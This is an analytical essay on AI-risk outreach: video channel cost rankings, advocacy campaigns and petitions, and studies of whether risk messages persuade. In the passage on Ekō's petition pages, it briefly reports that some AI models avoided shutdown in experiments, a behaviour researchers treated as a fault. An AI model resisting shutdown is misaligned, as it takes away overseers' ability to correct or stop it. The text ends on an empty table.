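| AI in Context | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 8 |
| *The Inside View* (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 |
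| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 10 |

Even the supposedly measured inputs contained errors large enough that correcting them could easily reorder the whole table. The figure for minutes watched on Trazzi's clips was about a tenth of the true one, and the views for the Future of Life Institute podcast included everything on the institute's channel. Abramovitch had credited Miles with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 and that, counting Computerphile, the total was nearer 144 million minutes, which makes 480 per dollar. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of time Miles had funded himself, which would make it 144 minutes per dollar.

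Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The next table shows this estimate and his comparisons as a cost per hour.

| Way of getting attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Cost of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, adjusted for quality | 150–300 | $0.20–0.40 |
| AI safety videos, by Mox's figure | About 120 | About $0.50 |
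| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 10 | $6 |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | About 8 | About $7 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8 | About $8 |

The comparison favours the first row, because only that row includes quality weights, which raise most channels' scores. Abramovitch suggests giving the Super Bowl a weight of three because its audience is mostly American, which would cut its price to under $3 an hour. The channels would still look cheap, especially as the advertising figures leave out production costs.

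### A short film as a worked example

One commenter applied the method to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views and had won the $20,000 grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

The prize isn't the same as the production cost, and the commenter didn't know whether it had covered Shepherd's expenses and time. Trazzi guessed that the film cost less than $20,000, perhaps under $10,000, but would have cost more if Shepherd had charged for her own work. The result depends heavily on the true cost.

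| True cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 456 |
| $20,000 | 228 |
| $50,000 | 91 |
| $100,000 | 46 |

The film would have had to cost about $570,000 to do as badly as advertising, at 8 minutes per dollar, so it was probably good value. The share of the film that viewers watched is less certain. Trazzi reports that viewers watch only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. At that rate, a $20,000 film would get 82 minutes per dollar. None of these figures include quality weights.

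Even with an accurate production cost, a donor wouldn't know what a similar prize would achieve. The institute had to run a contest to get *Writing Doom*, and most entries presumably reached far fewer people.

### The dispute over the measure

Viewer-minutes measure reach, but not whether people learn or act. One commenter compared using them to counting the bed nets a health charity hands out instead of the malaria cases those nets prevent. Abramovitch agreed that his real goals are career changes, protests and letters to governments. He called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement and expected later estimates to be more thorough.

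Dickens also doubted that all minutes are equally valuable, since a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value fell only slightly. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video of under a minute. Spartz pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos, which suggests they think clips have little influence. But advertisers pay for sales, whereas a short clip about AI may be the first time someone hears of the risk. Many listeners to a specialist podcast already know the argument.

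The quality weights come from very few people. Abramovitch set them after watching many of the videos and talking with Chen. He also asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them named Miles first. He had met about 46 of the 50 at Mox or at a regular social event, and the other four worked in AI safety. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the Rational Animations audience a 4. Trazzi objected that people name Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. Abramovitch conceded that his sample was skewed towards people in San Francisco and AI safety, but said the answers were so striking that 12 might be too low.

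Abramovitch's general reply is that anyone can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. That is useful, but it also shows how little can be concluded from the final ranking. Trazzi re-rated his own YouTube channel and raised its figure from 0.2 to 2.7, with no change in who watched it or for how long.

A deeper problem is that the weights suit a donor who wants to recruit researchers or win support, but not one who wants the public to reach its own view. Abramovitch and Chen considered setting audience quality by income, which would have made an average American worth seven average people. They dropped the idea as too controversial and imprecise, but they still value a computer science student far more than a typical viewer. The alignment weight also rewards persuasion. A video that gave a strong case for each side might score lower than a one-sided one, because part of it would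 carry a message the evaluator doesn't want to spread.

The formula divides by cost, which counts against expensive productions. Trazzi thought it odd that Rational Animations ranked so low when it had the most views and some of the best production. Abramovitch replied that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels together. That is a fair answer, though an expensive video can still score well. AI in Context's first video did so despite costing about $126,000, compared with $10,000 to $20,000 for a typical video elsewhere.

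Timing is a better objection than size, because a team pays for a video at the start and the video gains views for years. Dickens's figure of 36 views per dollar implies that the *AI 2027* video had about 4.5 million views in September 2025. It now has over 10 million, so each view has cost less than half as much as the ranking suggested. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, similarly argued that the method penalises young channels that are still growing. Abramovitch answered that every creator would predict growth, and that past results are the fairest basis for comparison. Another commenter noted that judging videos in general would also require counting the channels that failed.

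### What viewers did afterwards

Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. For a donor who wants more researchers, even a few such cases could justify the cost of the channel. But Abramovitch was asking in a community where he was much more likely to meet viewers who had changed careers than viewers who hadn't. Some of the three might also have found the field without Miles.

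The best evidence on what viewers do after watching comes from a channel that wasn't in the original ranking. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) reports that a video by Siliconversations led to more than 2,000 emails to elected representatives from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. The whole video was about how quickly viewers could send an email with ControlAI's tool. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views, which would have produced 35,000 emails at the same rate, but Trazzi believes it produced far fewer.

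Trazzi therefore proposes multiplying views by the share that lead to a requested action, and adding weights for originality and for how neglected a type of video is. This is closer to what campaigners want, but the weights would again depend on judgement. Counting actions such as emails would also favour videos that ask for something easy, and Trazzi admits that it could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

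Evidence that ordinary viewers changed their opinions is weaker still. The *AI 2027* video brought AI in Context nearly 200,000 subscribers, but subscribing doesn't show what they concluded about the risk from AI. Experiments in which people watch a video and then answer questions can measure persuasion, but the participants, unlike YouTube viewers, didn't choose the video.

One commenter, who makes interactive videos, asks participants at the start and end of a workshop how important the AI revolution is. The share comparing it to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. The workshop had no control group, and participants could probably tell which answer the organiser favoured, but creators could put similar questions to far more people in a YouTube video. Trazzi suggests a simpler measure: 80,000 Hours and ControlAI could publish how much extra traffic each video sends to their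 websites. That would count people who follow a link the same evening, but not someone who applies for a job in AI safety three years later.

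## Campaign organisations and their advertising, petitions and coalitions

Visits to a campaign's website matter mainly because of what visitors do next. To turn public concern into pressure, a campaign needs a message and a way to reach people, such as paid advertisements or press coverage. It then asks them to do something simple, such as sign a petition, write to a representative or join a protest. Finally, someone has to deliver the result to a decision-maker.

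ControlAI says it informs millions of people about superintelligence, helps tens of thousands contact their representatives, and briefs hundreds of policymakers. If those figures are right, very roughly one in a hundred of the people it informs contact their representatives.

Campaigners have to choose between actions that many people will take and actions that show commitment. Signing a petition takes seconds, so a politician learns little from it about how much the signer cares. A constituent who travels to the politician's office obviously cares, but few people will go. The table compares four campaigns. A dash means the organisation has given no overall figure for the campaign.

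| Organisation | Demand | Main methods | Known spending or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it, plus 32 other principles | Declaration, advertisements, petition, one-day Assembly | Up to $8 million for advertisements |
| ControlAI | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Briefings for lawmakers, letters from constituents, media work | – |
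| PauseAI | A pause until developers know how to keep powerful AI safe | Protests, volunteer lobbying, petitions | $200,000 grant to the US group |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An end to the race to build superintelligence | Film for cinemas, outdoor advertising | – |

### From a closed meeting to a declaration

The Future of Life Institute's campaign grew out of a private meeting in a New Orleans hotel. About 90 political, religious and community leaders attended, and none knew beforehand who else was coming, according to a Verge report that appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The report dates the meeting to early January, but the agenda lists 26 to 28 January.

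The guest list published by the Future of Life Institute includes people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union, as well as trade unionists, a pastor, a student, and a mother whose son died after a social media challenge. At least ten guests worked for the institute. The heads of PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were also on the list, so these campaigns are not entirely separate. Secrecy may have helped political opponents talk to each other, but it also left the organisers alone to choose who would represent the public.

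In *Keep the Future Human: Future of Life Institute*, Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum describes the discussions at a meeting. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, opened by warning of a race to replace people and asked for a declaration by the end. Participants then discussed the concentration of wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom and privacy. The organisers introduced the declaration at the end.

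The institute had written the preamble, which was published unchanged, including its statement that a "remarkably broad coalition" rejects the race. Participants may have had more influence on the principles. Hardin (2026) says in the institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans.

The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Its 33 principles range from children's development and data privacy to criminal penalties for executives. Only one mentions superintelligence, and it would prohibit development until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. A few others concern advanced AI, such as a requirement for off-switches and a ban on systems that can improve themselves autonomously.

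This range makes it easier to build a large coalition, because an organisation can join out of concern for children or jobs without having thought much about superintelligence. So far, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed the declaration. The individuals include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's first-term adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice. The signatories' names are public, and the institute asks for an institutional email address to help verify them.

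Organisations that sign may still have reservations. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, is listed as a supporter but published its own statement. In it, the institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. The institute also wants stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research, neither of which is among the 33 principles.

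### Advertisements and a petition

The declaration's own form invites "organizations and prominent individuals". The institute tries to reach everyone else through advertising and a petition.

The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began in February with a budget of up to $8 million, more than the institute spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. By March it was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin says the aim is to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. All five states elected a senator in November, which may have influenced the choice.

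About 30 million people live in those states, so the full budget is about 26 cents per person. Abramovitch estimated that advertising buys roughly 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. At that rate, the budget would buy 64 million viewer-minutes before production costs, or about four 30-second commercials per resident. That's enough for many people to notice the campaign, but hardly enough to explain how an AI system might escape human control.

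The petition comes from Ekō, an international campaign group, which promises in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives. On 4 September 2026, the counter on Ekō's *The Human Statement* showed 340,000 signatures, with a target of one million. On 11 November, Ekō was still asking for help to reach the million on *Pro Human Declaration*, a sign-up page made for an online creator.

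Ekō gives each signer a personal link and asks them to pass it to three people they trust. Its diagram shows one signature becoming three, then nine, then 27. If every invited person signed and invited three more, one signature would lead to more than a million after 13 rounds.

In practice some people will ignore the invitation. Suppose that every signer invites three others and one in ten of those invited signs. Each signature then leads to an average of 0.3 more in the next round, so 1,000 initial signatures eventually produce:

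1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1,430 signatures

The chain keeps growing only if more than one in three people sign. Sharing of this kind therefore adds to a campaign's reach, but campaigns usually still need to find new people through advertisements or creators.

The wording also varies between Ekō's pages. People who sign *The Human Statement* agree that powerful AI must remain under meaningful human control. *Say No To Reckless AI* has a longer text on work, creativity and relationships, and *Pro Human Declaration* lists the declaration's five themes. If Ekō adds these signatures together, the total will include people who agreed to different things.

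None of these sign-up texts mentions superintelligence. People have to open the full declaration to learn that it would prohibit superintelligence under present conditions. A parent who signs to protect children from chatbots could therefore count towards a total that a lobbyist later cites to support a ban.

*Say No To Reckless AI* also claims that some of the most powerful systems companies are building are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". This is misleading. Some models have avoided shutdown in experiments, but researchers treated this as a fault rather than a design goal. The campaign should be more careful, since it wants companies to be honest about what their systems can do.

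Ekō counts its own signatures, and outsiders can't verify the total. An official petition system is easier to trust. The British Parliament's petitions website publishes each petition's signature count, and the government responds to those that reach 10,000. Simon Guy Woolley used the site to call for a global agreement banning superintelligence. Petitions there still need someone to publicise them, and Woolley's had 63 signatures in June 2026.

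### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, and describes it as a one-day meeting of more than 650 "leaders & advocates". Unlike a citizens' assembly, it doesn't seem to have given ordinary members of the public a role. The participants included politicians of both parties, labour leaders and Hollywood actors, according to *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (Combs, 2026). The purpose was to convince Congress to act faster, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (Javaid, 2026), published before the event.

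The main attraction was that Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Bannon, on the right, would both speak. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating AI at home. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders planned a bill, while Bannon called for executive action because he thought Congress would be too slow.

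*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) treats the event as a sign of both a new political alliance and its limits. The disagreement over China matters a great deal for a ban on superintelligence, because a treaty requires some cooperation with Beijing and cutting China off from American technology could make that cooperation harder. Supporters of the declaration can disagree about this because its principles don't cover China.

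Reuters, The New York Times, Axios and NPR covered the Assembly, but there is less evidence that it affected legislation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill earlier in the month, so the event didn't prompt it. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The event may have encouraged her, but one day is little time to change a senator's mind, and she may have just chosen a convenient moment to announce her position.

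The Pro-Human AI Coalition launched on the same day, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, is on the steering committee with the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. McCourt and Aguirre are two of the coalition's five co-founders.

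The Pro-Human AI Coalition has members on four continents. Besides lobbying, it wants to design safer AI systems, create demand for them, and work with countries other than the United States and China. It also plans campaigns based on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". That is a sensible aim for campaigners, but the coalition's members also include research bodies, such as Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, which people may expect to inform them without trying to move them to act.

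### Letters, meetings and protests

ControlAI puts more effort than the Future of Life Institute into persuading individual lawmakers. It has also briefed the British prime minister's office. It believes constituents' letters make its briefings more effective, and says over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign "in part" because they have received thousands of messages.

It names these supporters and links to official parliamentary pages, so anyone can ask them whether they agree. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MP Anneliese Dodds. Together they make up about 9% of the members of the two houses, which is impressive for a small campaign with such a drastic demand, but far from a majority.

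AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* reports that the Canadian campaign calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The tracker names 16 MPs and senators from several parties. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, who number roughly 20. That probably explains much of the difference between the 16 names and ControlAI's count of more than 30. A party's collective support may be worth more than individual signatures when a bill comes to a vote, but it doesn't show that ControlAI persuaded each member separately.

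The claim about constituents' letters is much harder to check than the list of supporters. Lawmakers who get many letters may also represent places where people already worry about AI, and some might have signed after a briefing anyway. ControlAI could test the letters' effect by choosing half of the constituencies at random, encouraging people there to write, and comparing how many lawmakers in each half later sign. This would cost little, because ControlAI already has a letter-writing tool and a list of supporters.

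PauseAI relies more on volunteers. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* invited people to Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026 for the group's first national conference on grassroots lobbying. Volunteers would learn how to lobby and then meet the offices of their own members of Congress. The group hoped the event would help to "prevent AI from destroying the world". Unlike people who only sign a petition, trained volunteers can answer questions in person and return the following year. But the volunteers had to apply, and anyone who spends four days at such an event is far more committed than most voters.

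PauseAI Global, PauseAI's international organisation, also uses easier methods. Before an AI summit in India, it announced in *1.000+ signatures and counting!* (2026) that its petition had reached 1,000 signatures. It invited signers to use a tool that drafts a personalised email to their country's policymakers in under two minutes, and argued that every email makes it harder for decision-makers to ignore citizens' concerns. That is probably true of the first few hundred emails, but after that staff may notice how alike they are and count them as one campaign, especially now that anyone can have a chatbot vary the wording.

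Protests attract journalists and show that some people care enough to stand outside an office, but the size of the crowd is a poor guide to public opinion.

### The "Do not accept" film

In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched a campaign called "Do not accept" with the creative agency Don't Panic. The name plays on the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. The institute's chief executive said that the public "never agreed to the risks" of AI companies' race towards superintelligence. Plans include showing the campaign's film in cinemas and advertising outdoors in New York.

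The campaign got a mixed reception on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people already know the institute's arguments. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) welcomed the investment in communication but doubted that the film would convince a newcomer. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. Some viewers might confuse the term with Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

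rcc's second criticism is more serious. The film makes viewers feel that human extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence. It never explains how one would lead to the other. People have to visit the website for the argument, and rcc thought few would bother if the advertisement gave them no reason to take the claim seriously.

Caleb Biddulph replied that the name is fairly self-explanatory, and that people who don't follow AI news won't have heard of Trump's new term. Biddulph added that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films such as *The Terminator* how machines might turn on humanity. Biddulph also thought the field has plenty of intellectual arguments, and that some people respond better when an emotional appeal comes first. rcc agreed about emotion but not about *The Terminator*, saying that most people's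 idea of AI comes from bad help-desk chatbots.

Another commenter, Seth Herd, argued that any advertising is better than none. He reasoned that people expect a cause that matters to have advertisements, so a lack of them suggests that hardly anyone cares. On this view, a film can be useful even if it only reminds viewers of something they half know.

Herd's argument is reasonable for people who have already heard about the risk, but it doesn't address rcc's point about those who haven't. Leaving the word undefined also makes any support hard to interpret, though one sentence in the film could fix this. All three commenters were guessing, and a test on people outside LessWrong would be more informative than any of their opinions.

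### Results that outsiders can check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign is too recent to have claimed results. The other three have published figures of varying reliability.

| Claimed result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| 908 people and 313 organisations signed the declaration | Yes, from the published names |
| 340,000 people signed Ekō's petition | No, Ekō publishes only a total |
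| More than 650 people attended the Assembly | Roughly, since The New York Times reported several hundred |
| Over 125 British lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign | Yes, from the published names |
| Over 30 Canadian lawmakers support it | Partly, since one signature covers a whole party's MPs |
| ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers | Only by asking the lawmakers |
| Letters helped to win the British supporters | Not without a comparison group |
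| 1,000 people signed PauseAI Global's petition | Yes, Change.org displays the count |

The easiest claims to check are about who agreed to something. None of these figures shows that a campaign led a government to change a law.

### Advertising by AI companies

The AI company Anthropic has also paid to influence how people imagine the future. In July 2026 it showed a commercial during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. The commercial opens with a burning house. One voice asks whether people can trust AI, over pictures of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the commercial cuts to a cemetery. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions".

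Landymore (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that people soon mocked the ad online. Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, wrote that he had thought it was satire. Anthropic said in its announcement that people have many hard questions about AI and that it was the company's job to address them.

The commercial is unusual because it raises the same fear as the campaigners' material. It implies that viewers can rely on a company that worries about the danger. Sanders used the image of brakes at the Assembly two months later, but he wanted governments to apply them. A viewer who knows little about AI could easily miss the difference. A company could sincerely want people to discuss the risks and still benefit if they conclude that the company should manage those risks.

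Meta's 60-second commercial was more conventional and promised that the "future is for everyone". Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, argues that much of the public is rejecting such messages. Wilkins's evidence includes a Pew finding that 40% of American adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. But Pew published those figures in March, four months before the commercials, so they can't show how viewers reacted, though they may explain why the companies thought they needed to advertise.

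The industry also pays for political messages. At the Assembly, Sanders challenged the heads of AI companies to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who favour serious regulation. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Viewers of a World Cup commercial know that the company paid for it, but they may learn very little from a super PAC's name about who funds it. Most of the influencers who promoted pro-industry articles on chip exports didn't mention a sponsor.

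Campaigners cite this spending to justify their own, since companies would otherwise dominate the debate. That is a fair reason to advertise, but it doesn't make either side's message more accurate, and voters who see both have still heard from two groups that each want a particular answer.

### Persuading people and consulting them

All four campaigns chose their demands before approaching the wider public. People can sign, write or march in support, but they can't amend the text. Ekō's pages have a button for agreeing but not for disagreeing. Make.org's consultation before the Paris summit at least let people vote against a proposal.

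*Say No To Reckless AI* says that a million signatures would provide "a powerful public mandate", which is a stronger claim than having many supporters. A million people would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population. An elected government can claim a mandate because its opponents could vote too. A petition shows that some people feel strongly enough to sign, which politicians should know, but it doesn't measure how many others would have refused.

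The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The poll also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll is better evidence of agreement than a petition because respondents could pick the other side.

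The poll came too late for voters to help write the declaration's principles, though. Ekō dates the text to 28 January, the last day of the New Orleans meeting, and the poll took place on 19 and 20 February. The choice between strong oversight and fast, lightly regulated AI also left out moderate positions, such as letting companies continue under stricter testing.

A stronger defence is that AI companies haven't asked for the public's consent either. A government can lift a ban later, but people may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence, so keeping the choice open requires less of a mandate than closing it. I find this convincing as an argument for a temporary halt, although the delay would also harm people who might have benefited from new medicines. The argument also fits the declaration better than ControlAI's Canadian statement, which gives no condition for ending the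 prohibition.

The declaration's condition of "strong public buy-in" partly answers the objection, because it accepts that the public might eventually say yes. But the declaration doesn't specify who would decide that the public had agreed, or how. Poll results could change within months, and companies would have a strong incentive to advertise heavily before a poll. Participants at the New Orleans meeting discussed structured ways of gathering public feedback and warned against "superficial participation", according to Richardson's account, but no such process has followed.

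A citizens' assembly could work out what should count as buy-in and hear people who disagree with the institute. The institute would be a poor host because it already campaigns for a particular answer, but it could pay an independent organisation to run the assembly and let others choose the speakers.

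## Experiments on whether messages about AI risk change minds

Researchers can test how newcomers might react to a campaign such as "Do not accept" by showing people a message and measuring what they think afterwards. Several have done this with messages about AI risk. The studies with the weakest designs tend to report the largest effects.

### News items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate, ran some of the earliest tests. In December 2022 it surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI and answered the same questions before and after.

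For the main measure, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, in order of likelihood. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they moved AI up the list or added it for the first time. The share who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across groups, averaging 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

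In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50, and added a question about concern. A dash in the table means the Observatory gives that figure only in a chart.

| News item | Share who became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
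| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more effective. Over 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky's article in Time called for shutting down advanced AI development. Testing the effect of trust would require showing people the same article under different outlets' names. The groups were also small, and The Economist's lead over CNN amounts to two people.

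The awareness measure also tends to overstate how well the messages work. Someone who has just read an article about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction, even if the article didn't convince them.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* covers the same participants' views on a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4. The share who wanted AI labs to pause rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the labs didn't act rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the labs was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for that pause.

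The Observatory concludes that most participants thought labs should pause or consider pausing, but that majority includes people who answered "maybe". One reader also pointed out that participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys and whose American users are unusually educated and liberal. This makes the weak results for Fox harder to interpret, since Republicans might have reacted to it very differently.

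### Three minutes of reading

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a pilot study with even more striking figures. Wilson believes that safe AI depends on a mass movement and wanted to know which argument would best help to build one. He gave 100 Americans one of four texts, chosen at random for each person:

- a list of experts' warnings
- an explanation of how AI systems can follow goals too literally
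- an analogy in which an eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

Participants spent an average of three minutes on the text and the questions. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

These figures almost certainly overstate the effect, because Wilson didn't ask people for their views beforehand. He asked afterwards whether the reading had changed their concern, and people often can't tell how much a text has changed their mind. Someone who was already worried may answer "more concerned" just to express agreement. Wilson also offered three options for becoming more concerned and only one for becoming less. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family.

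A chatbot that argues for taking extinction risk seriously has the same problem. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* reports that users rate how much it changed their minds on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". Some positive ratings came from AI safety researchers, who presumably agreed with it already. Other people gave it zero because they already agreed, so the ratings mix persuasion with approval.

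A control group that read a neutral description of AI would have helped Wilson separate the two, because some of its members would probably also have said they were more concerned. Kestin and Soares collected numerical estimates before and after the Harvard book talk, and only a third of people raised theirs. That audience knew more about the subject, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much the form of the question matters.

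Wilson's random assignment does allow a fair comparison of the four texts. The story raised concern the most, by an average of 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for the text on literal goals. Differences this large could easily arise by chance in groups of 25 (p = 0.18). People spent over four minutes on the story and its questions, more than twice as long as on the experts' warnings.

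Wilson reports an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 and takes it to mean that the material had a moderate impact on concern. This is a mistake, because Cohen's f measures how much the four groups differed from one another. It would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics worry that messages about extinction draw attention away from AI's other risks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The Washington Post quoted critics who accused worried researchers of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others. If attention is limited, people frightened of superintelligence might care less about biased algorithms or deepfakes.

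Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them afterwards to suit the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

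The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

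Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The last column gives p-values adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses, since some would probably look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
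|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
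| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was small, but people saw only five headlines. In every group, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

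The only result that supports the critics comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would have less impact. The third experiment didn't reproduce this, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. Its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments is still a drop of about 0.15 points, so a slight distraction effect remains possible.

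These results largely settle one version of the dispute by showing that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't noticeably reduce people's concern about the harms AI causes today, at least immediately afterwards. This gives Hoes and Gilardi good grounds for saying that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated.

The results don't show whether talk of extinction distracts governments, journalists and funders. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a subject can drop off the agenda even if people care about it as much as before. Testing for this would require tracking laws, grants and news coverage over several years. In the Swiss citizens' assembly, loss of control was the subject that dropped out of the proposals, which is a small counterexample.

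### The argument for talking about jobs and children

Another criticism of extinction messages is that they fail to mobilise people. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which Seismic staff wrote with co-authors from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, makes this criticism and gives three psychological reasons. First, people avoid reminders of death and defend themselves against them, so a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get their attention and then prompt them to dismiss it. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them. Third, people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody can relate to an AI takeover in that way.

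The paper argues that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. For example, outrage over the suicide of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot could lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which would also help with catastrophic risks.

Some of these claims rest on much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Basis |
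|---|---|
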